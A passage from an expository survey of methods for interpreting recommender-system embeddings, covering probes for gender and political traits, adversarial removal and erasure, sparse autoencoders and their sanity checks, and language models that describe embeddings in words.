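Such a pure case is unlikely in matrix factorization with a penalty on large numbers. The third number would add to the penalty without improving any prediction, so training would shrink it to zero. Such a case is more plausible in a neural network that receives gender as an input. Some of the 99% in the podcast model could be of this kind.

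In a model that scores by dot product, one can calculate what a direction contributes. If w has length 1, the part of the score that runs through it is

(w · p) × (w · q)

For a given user, w · p is the same for every item, so the direction can change the order of two items only if their values of w · q differ. A probe on users measures w · p and gives no information about w · q.

Conversely, correlated traits can shift the rankings even when a probe finds nothing. Suppose a model's first number is 1 for older users and −1 for younger ones, and its second is 1 for people in cities and −1 for people in the country. Half the women on this service are older and live in cities, and half are younger and live in the country. Half the men are older and live in the country, and half are younger and live in cities.

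| Users | Embeddings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Women | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Men | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

No direction in this space correlates with gender, so a search for a gender direction would find nothing. But suppose there are four films, one at each of these points. Each user's top film is the one at the user's own point, which scores 2, while the others score 0 or −2. No woman then has the same top film as a man. A non-linear probe would find this pattern.

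A weak correlation can matter more than a probe's score suggests. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men like romance, and a recommender ranks a certain film first for only the users who do. If the embeddings contain no other clue to gender, the best gender probe is right 60% of the time. On 50 test users, guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten, so an analyst might dismiss the result. Yet the recommender ranks the film first for 60% of women and 40% of men.

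More generally, suppose rankings depend only on the embeddings, and no probe can predict gender from them with a balanced accuracy above b. Then the shares of men and women who see a given item can differ by at most 2b − 1, because with a larger gap, one could predict gender from whether the item was shown with a balanced accuracy above b. If b is 0.6, the largest possible gap is 0.2, as in the romance example.

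### Removing a trait

If a model's embeddings reveal gender, one can try to train a model whose embeddings do not. Ganhör and colleagues did this with adversarial training. They attached a second network, the adversary, to MultVAE's encoder and trained it to predict gender from the user's vector. They trained the encoder to make that prediction fail while still giving the decoder enough information to rebuild the user's history. During training, they reversed the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it back to the encoder, so that an update that would have made gender easier to predict made it harder instead.

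After training the new model, they froze it and trained a fresh probe on it. The table shows the probe's balanced accuracy and the model's NDCG, a measure of recommendation quality that is higher when the items the user chose rank near the top.

| Model | Probe, films | NDCG, films | Probe, music | NDCG, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultVAE, best version | 0.707 | 0.621 | 0.717 | 0.211 |
| MultVAE, end of training | 0.693 | 0.591 | 0.717 | 0.206 |
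| Adversarial MultVAE | 0.572 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.206 |

Adversarial training made gender much harder to predict but did not remove it. The fresh probes consistently predicted gender better than the adversary, so the adversary's failure does not prove that the information is gone. Even if the fresh probes were the best possible, a score of 0.572 would allow a gap of up to 14 percentage points between men and women on a single film, and a score of 0.609 would allow up to 22 points on a single track.

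The apparent loss in quality comes mostly from how Ganhör and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep. They chose the one whose adversary did worst, which was usually from the end of training. By then, ordinary MultVAE had lost about as much quality. A later study, *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024), extends the method to gender and age together.

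### Erasing a direction and re-measuring the rankings

One can also leave the trained model alone and erase a direction from the finished embeddings:

p′ = p − (w · p) w

This sets every user's position along w to zero. Erasing one direction may not be enough, because researchers have found that several directions at right angles can encode the same trait in word embeddings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore erased the left–right direction, searched for the next best one, erased that too, and stopped when no remaining direction correlated significantly with political position.

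They then computed 50 account recommendations per user with the original and the altered embeddings. Erasing political position increased the political spread of the recommended accounts by about half a standard deviation, and it changed the recommendations more than erasing any other trait they tried. The topics those accounts posted about hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between the two sets. This is much better evidence than a correlation that the model uses political position, because the test measures the recommendations themselves. But it shows this only for the reconstruction, and X's own system also applies further rules after ranking, for example to diversify the suggestions.

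Erasure cannot separate a trait from the tastes that go with it. If we erase the female-to-male axis of the hand-drawn film map, Gus no longer prefers *Braveheart* to *The Color Purple*. A woman with the same tastes would be at the same point on the map and lose the same preference, so the change does not show that the model had been using his gender. Erasure also misses anything that linear directions do not capture. In the example with age and place of residence, there is no gender direction to erase, so men and women would still get different films.

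Recommenders built on large language models allow a cleaner comparison, because the prompt can state a user's gender. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives a model the same preference profile twice, once with "The user is a woman" and once with "The user is a man", and compares the recommendations and the model's internal numbers. Because the profile is identical, tastes can't explain any difference in the results. However, this only tests how the model responds to a stated gender. Its output could be unaffected by the statement and still depend on a gender inferred from the user's history.

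All of these tests depend on their labels. The gender studies treat gender as binary, and both political studies used software to guess it from profile pictures and text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the guesses with the genders volunteers reported, and the software scored 0.84 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy. Mistakes in the labels lower a probe's score, so a weak result for gender may partly reflect the software's errors. Probes also can't find a trait that nobody has labeled, whereas sparse autoencoders search for features without a list of traits.

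## Can sparse autoencoders show what a model has encoded?

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from the embeddings alone, and the analyst then works out what each direction stands for. The method became popular for interpreting language models, and *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was an early attempt to apply it to recommenders, including SASRec.

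### Superposition

The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a neural network can represent more features than its embeddings have numbers, because each feature has its own direction and the directions may overlap. An embedding x is then a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is the direction of one feature and each a, which is zero or more, is the strength of that feature. The scheme works only if most of the a's are zero for any one user.

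Suppose a model has only two numbers per user to represent tastes for horror, musicals and westerns. It can give each taste a direction, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A user who likes only horror is at (1, 0). The dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so if we count negative values as zero, only horror remains. A user who likes horror and musicals is at (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. We still find the right two tastes, although at half strength. But a user who likes all three is at (0, 0), the same point as a user who likes none.

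Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, give a reason to expect superposition in recommenders in particular. The researchers, who work at Amazon, assume that each person's behaviour is a mixture of a few "behavioural modes", such as dog lover or new parent, and that each purchase comes from one of the modes. If a user's embedding is the average of the embeddings of the things they bought, then on average

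u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where w is the share of a mode in the user's behaviour and d is the average embedding of what a person purely in that mode would buy. This has the same form as the sum above. The derivation is exact for averages, but for a transformer it is only a plausibility argument. It also assumes that tastes come in separate modes, and Kozaczuk and colleagues allow that one can always split a mode or merge two of them. The theory therefore doesn't determine how many features there should be.

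### Encoder, decoder and penalty

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder multiplies an embedding x by a table of learned weights, adds a learned constant for each feature and replaces negative results with zero, a step called ReLU:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The vector z has one number, or activation, for each feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

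x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the features' directions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activation, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. A variant called TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst can choose the number of active features directly.

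The sparsity penalty removes most of the freedom to rotate that makes latent factors hard to name. Suppose a user has activations of 1 and 0 on two features at right angles. If we rotated them by 45 degrees, the same embedding could need activations of 0.71 and 0.71, which would raise the penalty from 1λ to 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the original features. But the analyst adds this penalty, just as the analyst adds the rules that fix the axes of a latent factor model. The recommender's own training usually doesn't reward using few features at a time.

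### From activations to a new ranking

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, carried out the whole procedure on a transformer similar to SASRec, using the 20-million-rating version of MovieLens. The steps were:

1. Train the recommender on the histories of 60% of the training users.
2. Run the histories of the other 40% through the model and save the 64 numbers that its first layer outputs at each position in a history.
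3. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on these vectors.
4. Label features by comparing their activations with the films' genres.
5. Intervene by encoding a vector, setting one feature to a new value, decoding the result and putting it back in place of the original vector. The later layers then run as usual and produce a new ranking.

Step 5 changes the recommendations slightly even if nobody changes a feature, because the reconstruction isn't perfect. Klenitskiy and colleagues measured the resulting loss in recommendation quality for different sizes of the penalty, again using NDCG.

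| λ | Active features per vector | Variance explained | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | | | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 96% | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 85% | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 68% | 0.087 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 34% | 0.058 |

They chose a λ of 0.1, where the features matched genres best and quality fell by only 2%. At that setting, about 102 of the 2,048 available features are active for each vector, which is more than the 64 numbers in the original vector. A person could take in nine features at a time, but the setting that leaves nine active lowers the recommender's NDCG by 13%.

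### Genres, and finer things than genres

For each genre, Klenitskiy and colleagues looked for the autoencoder feature whose activation correlated best with it. These correlations averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the model's own 64 neurons (the individual numbers in the vector). Horror had the highest at 0.71 and Crime the lowest at 0.29. The horror feature was active on 89% of the horror films in people's histories, and the crime feature on only 34% of the crime films. The researchers suggest that broad genres such as Action and Drama match less well because they appear in too many contexts.

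The comparison isn't quite fair, because the best of 2,048 candidates will usually beat the best of 64 even if all of them are random. A rough calculation can estimate the size of this effect. Linear probes trained on the same vectors reached an average correlation of 0.7 with the genres. If the 64 numbers vary equally and independently, a direction whose cosine with the probe's direction is c will have a correlation of about 0.7c with the genre. The closest of 64 random directions typically has a cosine of a little under 0.3, which gives a correlation of 0.2, the same as the neurons. The closest of 2,048 has a cosine of about 0.4, which gives a correlation a little under 0.3. So the larger number of candidates may account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

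The correlations also concern the film at each position in a history, so they show that the model has encoded the genre of the film a person has just watched, but not that it has encoded a lasting taste for that genre.

The more interesting features were ones researchers might not have thought to probe for. One was active on Japanese anime but largely inactive on animation in other languages. Others were active on non-English films, films from the 1980s, and films from around 2004 and 2005, regardless of genre. The recommender had no information about language or year, so it must have learned these patterns from viewing behaviour.

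Klenitskiy and colleagues also found a feature for the *Star Wars* series, another for *Episode I* alone and a third for *Episode IV* alone. This is an example of feature splitting, in which an autoencoder represents one concept with several narrower features. Kozaczuk and colleagues explain that splitting can lower the sparsity penalty over a whole population of users, because each narrow feature needs to be active for only some of them. Splitting makes the number of features a nearly meaningless measure of the number of concepts. It also makes it harder to test whether a model uses a concept, because switching off one *Star Wars* feature may leave the others in place.

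Matryoshka autoencoders are a proposed remedy. Alfasi and colleagues trained one with 50 features on the item embeddings of a matrix factorization model for Amazon's fashion products. The first five features had to reconstruct each embedding on their own, as did the first ten, and so on up to all 50. This is meant to make the early features general and stop narrow ones from replacing them. The labels became more specific along the sequence, but most of the early features got labels like "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which describe almost everything in a fashion catalogue.

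In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) tried the same design on films and music. The design made little difference for films. But for music, the early features corresponded to broad audiences, such as mainstream metal listeners, and the later ones to groups as small as fans of Nordic melodic death metal.

### Where the names come from

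A sparse autoencoder provides directions without names. The simplest way to name them is to match them to known genres, but naming a feature like the one for anime also requires information about language.

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, matched features to MovieLens tags. They ran each film through the model as if it were a user's entire history, recorded which features were active, and looked for features unusually active on films with a given tag. Tags for people and characters had the most distinctive patterns, with "Quentin Tarantino" and "James Bond" near the top. "Boring" and "BD-R", a type of disc, were at or near the bottom.

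Other researchers use a language model to name the features. Arviv and colleagues showed GPT-4.5 the items that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to name a theme if it found one. They checked the names against the datasets' own genre labels. In a matrix factorization model of films, all 50 films that most strongly activated the comedy feature were labeled as comedies, and the same was true of horror. For crime, only 52% had the matching label. The researchers argue that some of the films without the matching label did fit the theme.

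This check covers only the films that activate the feature most strongly. A feature whose 50 strongest films are all comedies could still be moderately active on hundreds of romances, and those activations also affect people's scores. A stricter test is to give the label to a second language model and ask it to predict whether the feature will be active on examples it has not seen.

As with the film databases, the names can only be as good as the metadata the language model gets, such as titles and categories. Kozaczuk and colleagues partly deal with this by asking the language model for a confidence score with each name, and they ignore features that score below 0.6 when they search for users. They expect the ignored features would make sense with richer descriptions. They may be right, but a list of confidently named features can still leave out some that matter to the rankings.

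Some features describe behaviour rather than content. In each of their models, Arviv and colleagues found a feature that was most active on very popular items. Kozaczuk and colleagues found features that tracked how much people watched rather than what they liked, and relabelled them before using them.

One can also try to measure whether a feature is coherent without naming it. Alfasi and colleagues calculate the average similarity between the products that activate a feature, giving more weight to those that activate it more strongly. But they measure similarity by the cosine between the products' embeddings, the same embeddings they trained the autoencoder on. A feature is active on items whose embeddings lie in a certain direction, so items that strongly activate it will tend to have similar embeddings whether or not people would see a resemblance. Alfasi and colleagues also tuned the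 autoencoder to maximise this score. And as the earlier example of rescaling showed, cosine similarity can change while every recommendation stays the same.

The coherence score and the label sometimes don't match. Feature 3 has a consistent label, women's apparel, but its score of 0.076 is among the lowest in a range from 0.075 to 0.201. Alfasi and colleagues explain that its products share a category but are far apart in the embedding space. They regard the score and the label as complementary evidence. But the label is closer to what we want if the aim is to put the model's numbers into human terms, and a high score doesn't show that a good label exists.

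### Which models tolerate a sparse reconstruction

An autoencoder can reconstruct embeddings closely and still scramble the rankings, because two items may have nearly the same score. If the scores are 1.50 and 1.49, an error of 0.02 is enough to reverse their order. Arviv and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss. For a sample of users and items, it penalises

(original score − score from the reconstructed embeddings)²

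Without this term, the top-30 lists from the reconstructed embeddings matched the originals poorly. Giving it more weight improved the match, but measured coherence peaked at intermediate weights. So an analyst may have to choose between features that are easier to understand and features that are more faithful to the recommender.

Spišák and colleagues compared two kinds of recommender, both themselves autoencoders, with a sparse autoencoder inserted between the encoder and the decoder. One was ELSA, a compressed relative of the item-to-item model EASE. With 32 active features per user, ELSA kept about 94% of its NDCG on films, and with eight it kept 87%. When the researchers trained the sparse autoencoder to preserve the angle of each embedding rather than its exact position, the figure for 32 features rose to 97%.

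The other recommender was MultVAE, the model from which Ganhör and colleagues tried to remove gender. Its embeddings were hard to reconstruct sparsely without losing quality, and training the autoencoder to preserve angles made the recommendations much worse. Spišák and colleagues attribute the difference to what the embeddings mean in each model. ELSA depends on angles, while MultVAE's encoder outputs a probability distribution, so distances matter too. They suggest that matrix factorization and other models that depend on angles may also tolerate sparse reconstruction, but didn't test this. One can't assume the method will work on whatever model a platform uses.

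Scale does not seem to be the obstacle. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) cites an online test of sparse embeddings in a production system with on the order of 100 million items, but the test was about compressing the embeddings, not interpreting them.

### Changing a feature

An intervention on a feature can test whether the model also uses what the label describes.

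Klenitskiy and colleagues set the features for five genres to values from −10 to 10 and counted the films of each genre in users' top ten recommendations. Each genre's share rose steadily with its feature's value, from almost nothing to very high. The new lists still reflected some of the users' other tastes. One user's original list consisted mostly of action films and thrillers. With the science fiction feature at 5, every film was science fiction, but many were also action films or thrillers. For values between −2 and 2, NDCG mostly fell by less than 10%. Beyond 5 in either direction, the loss could be large.

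These results show that one can control the model through the feature, but they are weaker evidence about what the model normally does. A value of 5 is higher than almost any in the data, and negative values never occur because the encoder replaces them with zero. In a model that scores by dot product, a large enough change along almost any direction will alter the ranking. Setting a feature to zero is a better test because it only removes what was there. When the researchers did this for a user whose whole list was science fiction, some of those films disappeared and others stayed. The model had evidently encoded this user's taste in other features as well.

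For a trait that already has labels, a linear probe works about as well as a sparse autoencoder. Klenitskiy and colleagues pushed the model's vectors along the directions their probes had found and compared the effect with that of using the autoencoder's features. The two worked equally well for science fiction, action and fantasy. The probe was better for children's films, and the feature was better for westerns, which are rare. As they say, this is a good result for a method that needs no labels, but it also means that the main reason to use a sparse autoencoder is to find traits that nobody has listed.

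Spišák and colleagues change the balance between features rather than setting one to a fixed value. They scale a user's activations so that they add up to 1, and then mix in the chosen feature:

new activations = (1 − α) × old activations + α × (1 for the chosen feature, 0 for all others)

With α at 0.15, boosting the feature for David Lynch added *Mulholland Drive* to the recommendations for a fan of classic Hollywood films, and boosting the one for love stories added *Casablanca* and *Titanic*. Across all users, mild boosts worked well in ELSA. In MultVAE, boosting the feature that best represented a tag failed completely, because many tags shared the same feature. Choosing the feature most unique to the tag helped only partly. This is surprising because MultVAE's features had looked the most interpretable on one measure, how narrowly activity is concentrated on a few tags or features.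 A good interpretability score therefore did not guarantee control over the recommendations.

Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used interventions against popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. They needed no metadata to find the relevant features. Instead, they made two altered copies of every user's history, one in which random popular items replaced the real ones and one with random unpopular items, and ran both through SASRec and a sparse autoencoder. For each feature they calculated

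d = (average activation on popular histories − average activation on unpopular histories) / standard deviation

and then lowered the features with a positive d and raised those with a negative d, by more if d was large. They measured the outcome with the Gini index, which is 0 if all items get equal exposure and close to 1 if a few items get nearly all of it. On a million MovieLens ratings, adjusting all 4,096 features lowered the index from 0.749 to 0.668, while NDCG fell from 0.117 to 0.111. Random noise that cost about as much accuracy left the index at 0.739.

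That is good evidence that the direction of the change matters, but it is less clear that the individual features are needed. When Ahmadov and Mansoury adjusted only the 1,024 features with the strongest link to popularity, the index was still 0.747, slightly worse than with noise, although noise reduced accuracy more. As their formula is written, each feature changes by the same amount for every user. The decoder only multiplies and adds, so the adjustment adds one fixed vector to every user's embedding. A single popularity direction from a probe might do the same, but they compared their method only with other ways of reducing popularity bias. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) makes the changes before the step that keeps only the strongest features, so their effect can differ between users.

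Ahmadov and Mansoury also switched features off. Exposure became more equal as they switched off more of the features linked to popular items, and less equal as they switched off more of those linked to unpopular items. This is better evidence that SASRec itself uses popularity, for the same reason that setting the science fiction feature to zero is a better test than setting it to 5.

The evidence that the fashion model encodes gender is much weaker. Alfasi and colleagues picked six features whose labels referred to women's products and multiplied the features' activations by 1.5 or by 0.5 for 50 users, with 50 recommendations each. Women's products made up 53% of the recommendations before the change, 54% after the increase and 52% after the decrease, a difference of about half a product per list in each direction. On average, more than 96% of the items on each list stayed the same.

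Alfasi and colleagues describe this as a causal validation of a "gender-sensitive axis". The shifts went in the expected directions. Larger multipliers gradually increased the women's share, and weakening the features made lingerie and bras rarer and jeans more common. But they report no comparison with six other features, so it's hard to say how large a shift to expect by chance. They also trained the autoencoder on item embeddings but describe the intervention as a change to users' representations, which the autoencoder may not reconstruct well. And because the features concern the gender a product is marketed to, even a large effect would not show that the model had encoded the gender of its users.

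An operator can also use features to make a recommender treat an item as something it isn't. Arviv and colleagues raised a genre feature in Bob Dylan's embedding until he appeared in the top 30 recommendations for people who mostly listen to metal or electronic music. They present this as targeted promotion.

### Would random features do as well?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the autoencoders' apparent success depends on learning the right features. They trained autoencoders on two language models, but prevented some from learning properly. In one version, the features' directions were random and fixed. In another, called soft-frozen, each direction began at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

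The soft-frozen version did almost as well as a normal autoencoder. In one test, a language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen version and 90% for the normal one. The two versions also scored about the same on editing facts in the model's output. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

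The soft-frozen features are not purely random, since a cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Fully random directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal training. Korznikov and colleagues say their findings criticise how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the method itself. But the evaluations they criticise resemble those in the recommender studies, which also rely on good reconstruction, sensible labels and successful interventions.

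Kozaczuk and colleagues reply that the problem arises when an autoencoder has very many features for each number in the embedding. On artificial data, they found that the soft-frozen version did about as well as the normally trained one only when this ratio was very high. The ratio varies widely across the studies.

| Study | Numbers in the embedding | Features | Features per number |
|---|---|---|---|
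| Korznikov and colleagues, language model | 2,304 | 73,728 | 32 |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues, films | 64 | 2,048 | 32 |
| Spišák and colleagues, films | 1,024 | 8,192 | 8 |
| Kozaczuk and colleagues, films | 256 | 1,024 | 4 |
| Alfasi and colleagues, fashion | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Arviv and colleagues, films | 20 | 22 | 1.1 |
| Arviv and colleagues, music | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |

The reply doesn't help Klenitskiy and colleagues, whose autoencoder has the same ratio as the language model's. The problem may even be worse for them, because random directions cover a space with fewer dimensions more densely. In the language model's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, compared with about 0.4 in their case. At the other end of the table, the objection and the appeal to superposition are both weaker. An autoencoder with 22 features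 for 20 numbers, or 70 for 100, can hardly be separating many overlapping features. It is closer to an ordinary factor model with a preference for sparse factors.

Kozaczuk and colleagues also left the soft-frozen comparison out of their experiments on real data because their ratio there is only 4. That is a reasonable guess from the artificial data, but still a guess, and the comparison would have answered the objection most directly.

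### Planting the answers

With real data, nobody knows which features an autoencoder should find. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial embeddings, each with 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found almost exclusively the most common features. If the same holds for recommenders, an autoencoder is most likely to miss the tastes of small groups, and its failure to find a feature is poor evidence that the model has not encoded it.

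Kozaczuk and colleagues got far better results with artificial users. They defined 75 behavioural modes, such as "Coffee Connoisseur" and "Drone Pilot", and gave each of 100,000 users a mixture of two to six of them. A language model wrote each user a purchase history in proportion to their mixture, with some unrelated purchases as noise. The researchers trained SASRec on these histories, averaged its vectors over each user's history to get an embedding of 256 numbers, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 300 features on the embeddings. They counted a mode as recovered if the cosine between its true direction and some feature's direction was at least 0.7.

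| Method | Modes recovered | Match with each user's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 97% (73 of 75) | 0.58 |
| Independent component analysis | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means clustering | 52% | 0.45 |
| Best possible linear method | | 0.78 |

The right-hand column is the average cosine between the true mixture and the estimated one. An autoencoder can evidently find nearly all the modes and still estimate much less accurately how much of each mode a particular user has. An explanation of one person's recommendations depends on that mixture.

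The test is also easier than it sounds, because Kozaczuk and colleagues built the data to fit the theory, with each user a mixture of a few separate modes. They shuffled each history, since the theory assumes that purchases are independent, and set the sparsity penalty so that the average number of active features matched the true average number of modes. The model had 256 dimensions for 75 modes, enough to give each mode its own, whereas Korznikov and colleagues packed 32 features into each dimension. The result shows that the method can work on a trained transformer if people fit the theory, but not whether they do.

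Feature splitting appeared here too. In a version of the experiment with simpler embeddings of 128 numbers, the typical feature had a correlation of only about 0.35 with its best-matching mode. Merging features that pointed in similar directions raised this to about 0.70. The researchers could confirm that the merged features were the right ones because the data was artificial, but this check isn't possible with real users.

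On real data, Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether the features could be used to find groups of people. One language model named each feature, and another scored how relevant each name was to a request such as "new parents". They then ranked users by their activations on the relevant features. In a set of Amazon purchases from about 5,000 Americans, new parents and people who had recently moved were on average 5.3 times as common near the top of the list as among all users, compared with 4.3 times for K-means. They warn that this method makes it easier to infer sensitive traits such as recent life events, although named features are also easier to find and remove.

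With films, the advantage mostly disappeared. The researchers trained SASRec and a second transformer, BERT4Rec, on a million MovieLens ratings and made 32 requests of this kind. With SASRec, the right users were 2.53 times as common near the top as in the whole population, compared with 2.16 times for K-means. With BERT4Rec, the figures were 2.38 and 2.41. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, the autoencoder gave a score to 98% of the right users, compared with between 81% and 85% for K-means. Its features were also more varied. The top five K-means features for the audience of *Jurassic Park* were all versions of mainstream comedy, while the autoencoder's covered five different themes, including science fiction.

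Kozaczuk and colleagues argue that K-means does well because superposition exists and the clusters approximate it. But we would also expect a near-tie if viewers simply fell into overlapping groups with similar tastes, with no further structure underneath. The search results are consistent with both explanations. They show that the features are useful for finding people, but not that the recommender uses those features to represent them.

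## Can a language model put a recommender's representations into words?

Even when a sparse autoencoder's features are well named, an analyst still has to combine them into a description of each user. Another approach is to give the whole embedding to a language model and ask it to describe the user in prose. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) presents such a system, called ELM, built at Google.

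### The adapter

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector. LLaMA-7B, an open language model, uses 4,096 numbers per token, while a recommender may use only 64 per user. An adapter is a small network that turns the recommender's vector into one the size of a token's:

adapter(p) = W₂ σ(W₁p + b₁) + b₂

where p is the user's embedding, σ is a simple non-linear function, and training sets the W's and b's. The result goes into the prompt where a word would otherwise be, and the rest of the prompt asks for a description of the person it represents. *ctELM* (2026) uses the same formula to describe embeddings of clinical trials.

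ELM's users came from a matrix factorization model trained on 25 million MovieLens ratings. The training steps were:

1. Pick five films that a user rated highly and five that the user rated poorly.
2. Ask a large language model, PaLM 2-L, to describe in ten bullet points a person with those tastes.
3. Give a smaller language model the user's embedding, with PaLM's description as the correct answer, and train only the adapter.
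4. Continue training with the adapter and the language model together.

Tennenholtz and colleagues found the separate third step essential, because a new adapter's output initially means nothing to the language model.

ELM was also trained on 24 tasks about films, such as summarising plots and writing reviews, and human raters rated most of the results highly. But the film embeddings came from a text encoder applied to plot descriptions and reviews, so ELM was turning encoded text back into words, which reveals little about recommenders. Only the user profiles came from embeddings based purely on behaviour.

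### How much gets through

*Large Language Model Can Interpret Latent Space of Sequential Recommender* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model can recover a user's history from a recommender's vectors. Its system, RecInterpreter, trains only an adapter and leaves the recommender and LLaMA-7B unchanged. With three of the four recommenders tested, including SASRec, LLaMA named more than five of a user's last ten films in over 35% of cases. Listing the ten most popular films got none right in 75% of cases.

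In an easier test, LLaMA received a recommender's vectors from before and after one film or video game was added to a person's history, and had to name the new item. With vectors from SASRec, it was right 94% of the time for films and 53% for video games. With vectors from GRU4Rec, an older recurrent network, it was right 53% and 17% of the time. The film results come from only about 95 histories.

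The test may also overstate how much information about the films is in the vector SASRec uses to rank items. That vector comes from the last position of a history, but Yang and colleagues combined the vectors from all ten positions before applying the adapter, so LLaMA may have named films that the last vector barely encodes. An analyst also usually has the history already, and recovering it shows that the model has encoded the films but doesn't show what it inferred from them.

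Recommending items from the vectors is a harder test than naming past items. Hossain, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?*, gave a language model matrix factorization embeddings through adapters, using the same two training stages as ELM. For Amazon beauty products, its top five suggestions included the person's next purchase 6.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for SASRec and about 0.2% at best for similar language models without the embeddings. A language model can evidently use the contents of an embedding, but this doesn't show that it can describe them. *SAILRec* (2026) reports that embeddings inserted this way affect a language model's predictions, but that the model can't read them as explicit concepts.

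### The language model's own knowledge

The main difficulty is that a language model has already learned a lot about films and the people who watch them. If it infers from Gus's embedding that he has seen *Dumb and Dumber*, it can add that he enjoys slapstick and prefers light entertainment, even if the recommender has encoded neither.

ELM's training encourages this, because PaLM generated the correct answers from ten film titles, not from an analysis of the embedding. The training can also make ELM leave things out. For example, a recommender may have encoded how many films a person watches, but PaLM couldn't infer that from ten titles, so its answers didn't train ELM to mention it.

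RecInterpreter gives a clear example of a language model adding knowledge that the recommender lacks. One of its recommenders, DreamRec, generates a vector for an ideal next item instead of scoring existing ones. When Yang and colleagues had LLaMA name these ideal items, 28% of the films and 49% of the games were not in the dataset. DreamRec had learned only from the item ID numbers in that dataset, so the new titles must have come from LLaMA. Yang and colleagues present this as a way to recommend items beyond the catalogue. A title from outside the dataset might still describe the vector fairly, as an example of a similar item, but the recommender has no score for that title to confirm it.

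*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in language models that describe the internal vectors of other language models. The first test used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3 as both models, the better of two methods answered 64% correctly. Llama 3 also scored 64% when it received the original text instead of the internal vectors.

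They then trained the model under study on facts about invented people with invented attributes, which the describing model could not know. Both methods scored zero. In the reverse experiment, only the describing model had learned the facts, so a faithful description should have contained none of them. The method that had scored 64% in the earlier test still answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. The other method scored 24% to 50%, but it generates many answers to each question and is marked correct if any of them is right. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses may explain some of the correct answers, but probably not the first method's 45%.

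These results don't transfer directly to recommenders. An adapter like ELM's is trained on the embeddings it translates, whereas Li and colleagues mostly used describing models that hadn't been trained on the invented facts. But their control is easy to copy. One could train a recommender on artificial data in which horror fans also love musicals, then check whether the descriptions mention that link. A language model relying on general knowledge probably wouldn't mention it.

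### Viewing history or embedding

Another check is to compare the text with what a language model writes from the person's history alone. Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *RecExplainer*, trained three versions of a language model to imitate SASRec. One received the titles of a user's past purchases, one received embeddings, and one received both. Each had to predict whether SASRec would score an item high or low for the user, and explain why. GPT-4 graded the explanations from 0 to 3. The results for video game products were:

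| Input | Agreement with SASRec | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Titles, without the training | 50% | 2.07 |
| Titles | 84% | 2.32 |
| Embeddings | 94% | 1.67 |
| Both | 92% | 2.52 |

SASRec computes a user's embedding from the same purchases, so the embedding holds no extra facts about the user. The gain from 84% to 94% therefore reflects information about SASRec. But the language model received both the user's embedding and the item's, so it could have reached 94% by learning to compare the two vectors, as SASRec does, without any understanding of what they mean.

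The explanations support this suspicion. One user had bought an Xbox charging kit, two adapters and a Wii U console. The embedding-only version got the charging kit right but added controllers and a keyboard that the user had never bought. Lei and colleagues attribute these errors to the information lost when SASRec compresses a history into one vector. GPT-4's grading penalised the errors, but they may be informative, because the invented purchases resemble the real ones and SASRec may barely distinguish between them.

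The grades measure plausibility more than faithfulness, since the criteria for a good explanation include being persuasive and informative. They also seem inconsistent with the agreement figures. An explanation with a wrong prediction is supposed to get 0, so a model that agrees with SASRec half the time should average at most 1.5. The untrained model averaged 2.07, which suggests that GPT-4 gave credit for the vague answers that, according to Lei and colleagues, the untrained model often produced.

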